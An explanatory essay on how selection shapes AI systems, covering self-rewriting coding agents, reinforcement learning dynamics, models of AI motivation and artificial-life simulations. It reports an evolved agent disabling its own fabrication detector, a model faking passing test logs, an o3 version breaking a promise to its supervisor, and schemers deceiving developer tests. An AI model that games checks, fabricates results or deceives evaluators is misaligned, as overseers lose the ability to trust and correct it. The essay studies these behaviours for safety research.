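Most of these programs have no goals and do not act in the world. The scheduling rule, for example, recovers a great deal of computing capacity, but it only calculates a priority from a few numbers, so no amount of selection for better priorities would make it seek capacity for itself.

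Computing time is the only resource that some of these programs could usefully take. A program that searches for mathematical objects will usually find better ones if it runs for longer, so the evaluator imposes a time limit. If the limit did not count background processes, selection would favour programs that started them. This would be very simple acquisitive behaviour, with no drive behind it, and a limit that counted those processes would remove the advantage.

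Random mutation has to find a complicated strategy piece by piece, and the pieces may be useless separately. A language model has learned from human descriptions of hoarding, monopoly and bluffing, and could propose any of them in a single edit. If such a strategy raised the score, a search using a language model would probably find it much sooner than random mutation would. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote the model's training text, though not the model itself. That text also contains many arguments for fairness and restraint, so the model's suggestions won't necessarily lean towards greed.

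Evolved prompts are riskier than evolved formulas because a capable model acts on them. PromptBreeder evolved prompts only for tasks such as school mathematics, but the same loop could evolve instructions for an agent that trades or negotiates. An instruction such as "Build up reserves before doing anything else" would spread if it raised profits, and the agent would use all its skill to follow it. Fernando and colleagues suggest evolving prompts for models that compete in debates, where a prompt's score would depend on how badly its rivals did. Other researchers already evolve programs that fight for a computer's memory and coding agents that can rewrite themselves.

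## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a population of coding agents. An existing agent produces a new one by rewriting a copy of its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve's language model improves a population of programs that doesn't include the model itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes half of its name from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, most changes to real software can't be proven helpful in advance, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests the result.

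### What the agents change and inherit

A coding agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code around it, which contains the model's instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
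3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents can rewrite their instructions, tools and working methods, but not the language model, the o1 step, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Selection therefore acts on the code around the model, and what the model learned in training stays the same across all agents.

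A child inherits all of its parent's code, including the tools it will use to write its own children. If an agent builds a better editing tool, its descendants edit with it. PromptBreeder similarly evolved its mutation-prompts, but here selection can act on the whole agent that produces the variation.

### The rule for choosing parents

Let α be the share of tasks an agent solves and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

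w = s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n)

The chance of becoming a parent is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. For three invented agents, the rule gives:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Children | s | h | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 24% |
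| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 11% |

A has the best score, but B is more likely to be chosen because A has four children. If none of the agents had children, A would have a 61% chance of being chosen and C would have a 6% chance.

The method meets Lewontin's three conditions, and it is breeder selection because people wrote the test and the copying rule. Unusually, the archive never discards an agent. AlphaStar's league also kept its old players, but only as opponents, whereas an old agent in this archive can become a parent at any time.

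### Gains and ablations

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the method for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real faults in open-source Python software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also tried versions with one part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
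| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from the small set of tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Letting agents inherit the editor, instead of having the first agent write every change, raised the score by about ten percentage points. It also seems to have made the edits safer, since 51% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote the changes. In terms of the Price equation, selection had improved the transmission term. The archive mattered even more. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a method that always built on the best agent would have abandoned that line.

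These comparisons used the same number of rounds but different amounts of money. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without inherited editing cost about $10,000.

The evolved agents could view a few lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and called a language model again to pick the best. Some of these improvements also helped with other models. The best SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with a different model, gained just over one point when the researchers switched it to either of these Claude models.

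### A perfect score without a solution

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case it produced a log showing that six software tests had passed, though it had run none. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this behavior, with a score that rose as fabricated tool use declined. To detect fabrication, they relied on markers that an agent's code added to its log whenever a tool actually ran.

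After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2 through real but partial repairs. Another had scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry, but instead of solving the problem it had disabled the detector by removing the markers, against its instructions. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, the researchers caught this because the archive records every change in an agent's lineage.

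As with AlphaEvolve's loose evaluators, selection favours whatever raises the measured score:

measured score = real success + error in the measurement

The copying rule uses only the sum. Suppose one agent makes a real repair and scores 0.3, while another makes an edit that stops the detector from working and scores 0.9. If neither has children, the rule from the main experiments makes the second agent about eight times as likely to become a parent. The second agent's edit may also be much easier to find than the repair, as it was here.

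The edit replaced the markers with a tidier form of record, so it could have been a clumsy attempt to improve the log or a deliberate trick. Selection would favour the edit either way, just as it favoured cooperation among Krueger and colleagues' single-number learners.

Intent could still make gaming more common, since a language model can propose cheats it has read about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues normally hid the checking code from the agents and saw more gaming when they left it visible, which is hard to explain if every case was an accident.

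Cheating was also possible in the main experiments, because the o1 model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had stored answers. The gains on other benchmarks support this finding, since memorised answers would not have helped there.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

A coding agent that programs well is not necessarily good at producing better agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule accounts for how many children an agent has, but not for how well they perform. SICA, a similar system from April 2025, keeps building on its best-scoring agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA improved from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks.

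In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) instead pool the test results of each agent and all its descendants, and choose parents by the fraction of tests passed.

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 20 and 22. Agent B solved only 24, but its children solved 33 and 36. A's own score is higher, 50% against 40%. But A's family solved 72 of 180 tasks (40%) and B's solved 93 (52%), so the new method would tend to pick B. The choice is partly random, especially for families with few test results.

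The researchers checked how well each method's measure predicted the best score among an agent's later descendants. A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44. Its best agent also beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's by less than the correlations suggest, solving 56.7% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks against 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time, although part of that reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel.

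Choosing agents by their descendants' scores selects more directly for the ability to produce good successors, which evolutionary biologists call evolvability. Averaging over a family reduces the effect of one agent's lucky result, but it does not remove the incentive to game the test, because an inherited trick raises the whole family's scores.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed how agents produce variation. Earlier systems usually based an edit on one failed task. In this system, an agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage tackled a task that the first agent failed. In the second case, it adapts the other agent's approach to its own code, so useful methods can spread between lineages without any exchange of code. With a fixed open-weight model, the method raised the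 score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

### Letting agents rewrite the improvement procedure

The o1 step in the original system was fixed and designed for programming. Getting better at programming also helped an agent edit itself, but getting better at a task such as reviewing scientific papers does not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed step. Each of its agents contains both the code that does the task and the code that decides how to improve that code, and can rewrite both.

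To test whether the improvement procedure itself had got better, they took agents evolved on paper review and robot training and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task code only | 10 points |
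| Improvement procedure only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is good evidence that the agents had evolved a more useful way of improving agents. They had built a memory of past experiments and tools for comparing results across generations. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the initial grading agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. The head start also faded over 200 rounds in which agents could keep changing the procedure. Those with the earlier experience reached 64% and those without it 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

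In most of these experiments, the agents could not change the rule for choosing parents. In one experiment, the newest agent could rewrite that rule too. Starting from random choice, the agents reinvented well-known search methods that balance high scores against rarely tried options. The agents averaged 0.49 on two tasks, compared with 0.43 under random choice and 0.53 under the researchers' own rule, though the differences could be due to chance.

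An agent that can write the selection rule affects its own selection much more directly than one that can only change its score, because it could write a rule that favours its own descendants. Some of the evolved rules included a bonus for recent agents, which would benefit the agent that wrote the rule, but this is an ordinary search technique and nothing suggests that it served any other purpose.

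Researchers have also started to let the test change. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent so that the test gets harder as the agent improves. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that, on Polyglot, a reviewer agent gives a first judgement before the full benchmark run. A changing test could prevent agents from relying on one trick, but a reviewer that evolves can also develop weaknesses for the coding agents to exploit. AIDE², another 2026 system, is more cautious and keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

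### Use of computing power and permissions

None of these studies reports acquisitive behaviour, such as an agent seeking wider permissions, more network access or a larger budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they evolved. Sakana AI reviewed the code changes and found only attempts to improve coding.

Higher-scoring agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine generally used more computing power and cost more to run than the first one, partly because they tried a task several times, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The extra computing power went towards the assigned task. The score did not account for running costs, so selection did not discourage extra attempts that helped even slightly. Subtracting those costs from the score would show whether agents stop making extra attempts when doing so no longer raises their score,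 but neither Zhang, Hu and colleagues nor Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report such a test.

Some hyperagents also wrote code to plan around the number of rounds left, making bold changes early and cautious ones near the end. The total number of rounds was fixed, and they did not try to increase it.

The fact that nothing worse appeared is only modest evidence about what this kind of selection would favour elsewhere, because the agents worked in closed environments with time limits and restricted network access. They also had no rivals to take resources from during their tests.

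## Reinforcement learning as selection among behaviours

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps several agents and chooses among them. Most language models are never selected in this way, but they usually go through reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn more reward more probable. Reinforcement learning may also be a form of selection, if a population can consist of behaviours instead of agents.

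Lewontin's conditions do not specify what the members of a population are, so they can be a model's answers to a question. These answers vary, and some earn more reward than others. After an update, the model's answers mostly resemble its earlier ones, but the kinds that earned more reward are more common. The psychologist B. F. Skinner compared animal learning to natural selection on similar grounds in 1981. Heredity is the condition that fits least well, because a behaviour becomes more probable instead of leaving offspring, but in the simplest case the mathematics of the two processes is identical.

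### The replicator equation

Suppose an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. It has one number, θ(a), for each action a, and a softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b)

Let r(a) be the reward for action a, and r̄ the average reward at the current probabilities. Raising θ(a) makes a more probable and every other action less so, which changes the average reward at the rate π(a)(r(a) − r̄). An ordinary policy gradient moves θ(a) in proportion to this slope. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes θ. For a softmax policy, this removes the factor π(a) and leaves

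dθ(a)/dt = r(a) − r̄

The growth rate of π(a) is the rate at which θ(a) rises, minus the average of that rate over all actions. The average is zero, because rewards average r̄. So

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. In biology, π(a) is type a's share of the population, and r(a) is that type's fitness. Types with above-average fitness become more common, and the others decline.

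For example, suppose behaviour A starts with a share of 1% and earns a reward of 1.0, while the only other behaviour, B, earns 0.8. The ratio of A to B starts at 1/99 and grows in proportion to e^(0.2t), so A reaches a share of 50% after ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 time units.

| Time | Share of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.802 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.814 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.900 |
| 35 | 92% | 0.983 |
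| 46 | 99% | 0.998 |

The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, which is 0.0004 at the start and 0.01 when the two behaviours are equally common. Selection is slow when nearly all the behaviour is alike, and it stops when no variation is left.

The ordinary policy gradient favours the same behaviour but at a different speed. It multiplies the growth rate of the ratio by 2π(A)π(B), so at a share of 1%, A gains on B at about a fiftieth of the natural gradient's rate. A takes about 270 time units to reach a share of half. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind to forecast a language model's behaviour after reinforcement learning from the version before it. How common a behaviour was beforehand had some predictive value, but the forecasts were more accurate when they also included its advantage under the reward.

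### Behaviours that share parameters

The derivation gives every behaviour its own θ. In a deep network, behaviours share parameters, so an update that makes one more probable also affects others. Let g(a) be the list of slopes of ln π(a), one for each parameter, and let k(a, b) measure how far g(a) and g(b) point in the same direction (their dot product). Under an ordinary policy gradient,

growth rate of π(a) = sum over b of π(b)(r(b) − r̄) k(a, b)

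A behaviour that earns less than average can spread if it shares enough parameters with a successful one. The replicator equation does not account for this effect. Similarly, when a gene affects two traits, breeders who select for one also change the other.

Training can also reinforce only behaviours that the model tries. If a model gives eight answers to each question, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers appears in about 8% of the groups of eight. One that occurs in one answer in a million appears in about one group in 125,000, so training may well end before it can spread. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first.

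Much of what reinforcement learning does to language models seems to be selecting among things they could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports small, gradual changes, concentrated in features that control formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from training. Other researchers have found that prolonged training extends a model's abilities, so this may not hold for the longest runs.

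### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning. Their population consists of question-answer pairs, and the fitness of a pair is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Some traits of an answer, such as whether it is flattering, don't depend on which version of the model gives it. For these traits the transmission term is zero, so any change in the trait's average comes entirely from selection.

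Researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, the researchers tested the model with wrong suggestions. Models from the runs where at least half the suggestions were right followed almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models from the 10% and 25% runs, or on models trained without suggestions. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so the model had nothing to gain by following it.

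The covariances predicted the change in this tendency to within 0.033. Because the Price equation is true by definition, this close match mainly confirms that the researchers measured its terms well. The more informative finding is that following suggestions spread because it was correlated with being right, and persisted in a test where it led the model to wrong answers. A habit of gathering resources could spread in the same way if it usually accompanied success in training, though the study did not test for such a habit.

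The result also affects how to read the Price equation for a population of agents, because what counts as transmission at the level of agents can be selection at the level of behaviours. In AlphaStar's league, all of the main agents' improvement counted as transmission, even though reinforcement learning was strengthening some behaviours within each agent at the expense of others. Selection at the two levels can also act in opposite directions, as it did when Krueger and colleagues' outer loop favoured cooperation while each learner's own training favoured defection.

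### The behavioral selection model

In principle, the same reasoning applies to whatever inside an AI produces its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call this a cognitive pattern, a computation that influences what an AI does. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it grab any rubbish in the centre of its view. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it. In their model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected.

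Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the AI expects to lead to a particular result. The term is used only to predict behaviour, so an AI can have a motivation without having feelings or a long-term goal. Suppose training rewards a coding agent for the number of tests its program passes, and two of the ten tests wrongly reject correct code. An agent motivated to write correct code passes eight tests, while one motivated to pass tests can pass all ten. Training therefore favours the motivation to pass tests, even though the developers wanted the agent to be motivated to write correct code.

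Mallen and Shlegeris describe three classes of motivation that could earn the maximum reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue selection itself or something that closely causes it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Another is the influence-seeker, which tries to keep its influence over what the AI does once people are using it.
- *Schemers* pursue something that being selected would help them achieve. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would behave well in training so as to be in a position to make them later.
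- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrow motives, each useful in part of the training. An AI might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing the reader when it chats.

Reward-seekers and influence-seekers behave differently when developers truthfully offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, although this reveals its motive and developers will then try to remove it, while an influence-seeker declines in order to stay in use. In ordinary training, all these motivations can produce the same behaviour and so earn the same reward. The differences matter after training, when schemers are the most likely to seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal, while a kludge might keep behaving much as it did in training.

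Acquisitive motives can arise in two ways. A schemer gathers resources after its selection, as a means to its goal. An AI could also come to value gathering resources in coding tasks because doing so earned reward there. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this second motive would not earn the maximum reward by itself, since the agent eventually has to use the resources to do the task. It could still survive as one motive in a kludge.

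### What the model starts with

Selection determines which motives grow, but the result also depends on how common they were to begin with. The replicator equation makes this exact. A behaviour's share at time t is proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)t)

where π₀(a) is its starting share. If behaviour A had started at one in a million instead of 1%, it would have reached half after about 69 time units instead of 23. Making its starting share ten thousand times smaller only triples the time. In real training, the more serious obstacle for such a rare behaviour is that the model may never try it.

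Mallen and Shlegeris use "priors" for everything other than selection that affects which motives emerge. Training on human text is a large part of this, and they argue that many current models finish reinforcement learning without discovering tricks that would have earned more reward. A general motive may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. A very large number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, but thinking about such a goal before every action takes time that a reward-seeker saves. A schemer in training also puts all its effort into getting reward, so it might lose unused machinery for anything else. It would then seek reward for its own sake, much as humans came to like sugar for its own sake.

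One reader objected that counting possible goals doesn't show how probable they are without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Another argued that the first dangerous AI systems will probably be far from optimal, so priors deserve more attention than maximum fitness. Both points seem right. They are compatible with the claim that reward strengthens or weakens motives, but they make it much harder to predict which motive will become dominant.

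### Developer testing as a second layer

Developers test a model after training it, and may then retrain or discard it. This is an outer loop of selection, often run by hand, and its criteria differ from the training reward. A reward-seeker does well in training but should fail a test that honestly offers it reward for bad behaviour. Schemers and influence-seekers have a reason to pass such a test, because they need people to deploy them.

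Suppose developers produce 20 candidate models, of which ten have the intended motives, eight seek reward and two scheme. A test catches seven of the reward-seekers but neither of the schemers, which pass by deception. Among the 13 models that remain, the proportion with the intended motives has risen from 50% to 77%, so the test is well worth running. But the proportion that scheme has also risen, from 10% to 15%.

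This layer fully meets Lewontin's heredity condition only when developers build new models from those they kept, or at least reuse the training recipe. It becomes riskier when they repeatedly adjust training until a model passes, because this may teach models to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praised the model but said it leaves out reflection, in which an AI examines and revises its own motives. In a clarification in May 2026, Mallen agreed that the omission was important and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects culture to matter once AI systems share memories and learn during use, as it does for people, whose motives come in large part from sources other than genetic selection. The model is therefore more useful for systems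 that mostly keep the motives training gave them than for systems that rethink them.

### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

Researchers have studied reward-seeking more closely than any other motive. It differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that spun in circles to collect points, hacking its reward without any concept of reward. Conversely, a language model that decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

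*Physics of RL* (2026) asks when training should favour thinking about reward over simply learning what works. If p is the chance that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt, its expected reward is

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where S is its average reward when it reasons this way and L its average when it relies on local skill. The share p grows while S exceeds L, much as in the replicator equation, but S and L also improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage that local skill is slow to overcome, or if it improves so quickly that it overtakes.

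With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much selection in one environment affects behaviour in the others. In an invented example, reward-seeking starts with a share of 0.1% and gets 0.1 more reward than local skill for 20 time units, after which the two get equal reward. With one environment, the share of reward-seeking rises only to 0.7%. If there are 51 such environments, and each adds a tenth of its own selection pressure to each of the others, the total pressure in each is six times as strong and the share reaches 99%.

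In the toy model, reward-seeking dominates once the number of environments passes a critical value. This value is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity gave similar results, under the assumption that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so varied training may simply favour general skills. According to the post, the same analysis could apply to power-seeking as a means to other goals, if it helped in enough environments.

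### Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The researchers studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. To find out whose wishes each version followed, they trained two copies of it to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned from invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the second from documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style they had been taught the grader preferred, that version was following the grader's wishes.

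The researchers did this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority it was paired with. Preferences between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models hadn't just become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected all the pairings. The increase in following the grader was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

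Another experiment set honesty against finishing a job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
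|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like an improvement.

The method also gave sensible results for models with known motives. An open OpenAI model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards sided with the grader by 86 percentage points on one feature, up from 33 before that training. For a similarly trained Kimi model, the figure rose only from 2 to 15.

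These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, but the main result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. If so, the amount and variety of training matter, as they do in the toy model.

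Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, has since proposed a more general way to measure such pressures. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

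None of these studies measured acquisitive behaviour, but *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks creates pressure to seek power as a means to other goals, and that later training on examples could remove much of it. Selection can also favour restraint. When OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded beneficial traits to a model's reinforcement learning, the model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of tests in areas the extra training had not covered.

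### Where the line between evolved and engineered falls

The number of agents in training is a poor guide to whether a system can acquire motives that nobody chose. The anthropomorphism objection depends on a boundary between evolved creatures, which have drives of their own, and engineered systems, which have only what their designers put in. If the use of population methods marked that boundary, a network from population-based training would be at least partly evolved and o3 would be purely engineered. But most of the improvement in population-based training seems to have come from learning within each network, and the same kind of learning made o3 side more with its grader. Mutation and filtering can also approximate gradient descent.

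The o3 result also weakens LeCun's claim that machines will have a drive only if people hardwire it. o3's developers rewarded good scores, and its tendency to work out what would score well grew during training, though nobody had programmed it to do this. That tendency is very different from wanting to dominate, but it arose through training, a possibility that LeCun's objection leaves out.

A defender of the objection could answer that this use of "selection" is too broad, since it covers every kind of learning from success. That is reasonable, and a biologist may prefer to keep the word for things that reproduce. But the defender then has to explain why reinforcement learning could not produce similar drives without reproduction. Accepting the broad sense does not rescue the objection either, because if selection in that sense is everywhere in AI training, its absence cannot be what makes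 AI safe.

Natural selection nearly always favours some effort to stay alive, because an animal that dies young leaves no offspring. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour becomes more likely when the attempt it belongs to scores well, even if the agent shuts down immediately afterwards, because the weights remain and training continues from them. Training therefore favours staying in operation only when a shutdown would cut off reward that the agent could still have earned. This seldom happens when a model answers a single question, but it happens much more easily in a task that lasts for days, where an interruption can take away most of the agent's score.

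## Digital populations that compete for memory or energy

In some computer simulations, organisms copy themselves using memory, processor time or energy that they have to get from their surroundings. They have no saved weights from which they could be restored if they stop running. In most of these simulations, nobody scores the organisms on a task. Artificial life researchers build the simulations mainly to study evolution, and the results are the closest thing in computing to the natural selection that the anthropomorphism objection refers to.

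### Tierra and its parasites

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described one of the earliest of these worlds, a simulated computer called Tierra. Its memory usually held 60,000 instructions. Each run began with one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself. Its descendants competed for two resources:

- *Processor time.* Every program had its own simulated processor, and the system ran each one for a short slice in turn.
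- *Memory.* To reproduce, a program claimed a free block of memory and wrote its copy there. The copy then got a processor of its own.

When memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that caused the most errors. The system also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which introduced variation among the programs.

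A program could write only to its own memory, but it could run its neighbours' code. Parasites that exploited this soon evolved. The first program marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so a single flipped bit could turn the first marker into the second. A mutant with this error measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and passed on only the first 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, but their search for one extended a few hundred instructions beyond their own code and often found a neighbour's.

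Copying a 45-instruction parasite takes little more than half as long as copying an 80-instruction host, so parasites multiplied quickly while hosts were nearby. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches for them failed, the reaper removed the parasites, and the hosts recovered. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than half an hour on Ray's laptop.

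Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and loaded the hyper-parasite's location and size into it. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then spread. They could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Cheaters as short as 27 instructions later invaded these groups and captured control as it passed between members. In Ray's words, the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". People had set the rules for memory, processor time and death, but much of what a program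 needed to survive depended on the other programs around it.

The way Ray allotted processor time largely determined whether selection favoured programs that held more memory or less. When every program got the same slice of time, small programs had the advantage. When he gave large programs more time per instruction than small ones, programs grew, usually to several hundred instructions but in one run to more than 23,000, nearly 290 times the length of the first program.

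### The Avida organisms that evaded a test

Avida, a later system, gives organisms extra processor time for performing calculations. People choose which calculations are rewarded, so Avida combines self-copying with a kind of task score.

The best-known episode comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, wanted to study how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations while keeping them from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

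The organisms' copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms began to perform the rewarded calculations only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit afterwards, whereas one that always performed them would fail. Never performing them would let an organism pass but gain it nothing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

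The account is first-hand, since Ofria is one of the paper's authors, but it is only a few paragraphs long and includes no data. Readers can't tell how many populations did this, how much faster they became or which instructions detected the inputs. Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the episode doesn't show how often such things happen.

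The explanation is plausible, though. A filter that deletes every fast mutant it detects leaves the ones it misses to multiply, and this can happen without the organisms having any concept of a test.

### Inherited likes and dislikes

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman designed simulated creatures that each had two small neural networks. The action network chose the creature's moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. If the rating rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if the rating fell, it became less likely to do so. Offspring inherited both networks with mutations.

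This is an evolved drive in a fairly literal sense. It resembles the evolved reward weights of the Capture the Flag agents, except that nobody ranked the creatures or decided which events counted as good.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world, a grid with plants, predators and trees to hide in. In their version, a plant gives a signal of 0.67 from three squares away and 0.83 from two. If a creature's evaluation network has a positive weight for plants, its rating rises as it gets closer, so it learns to approach them. A creature with a negative weight learns to keep away and will probably starve. Reproduction requires 60 units of energy and a plant supplies up to 100, so positive weights for plants should spread.

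They ran 4,000 trials of each type of population, for up to 2,000 steps:

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

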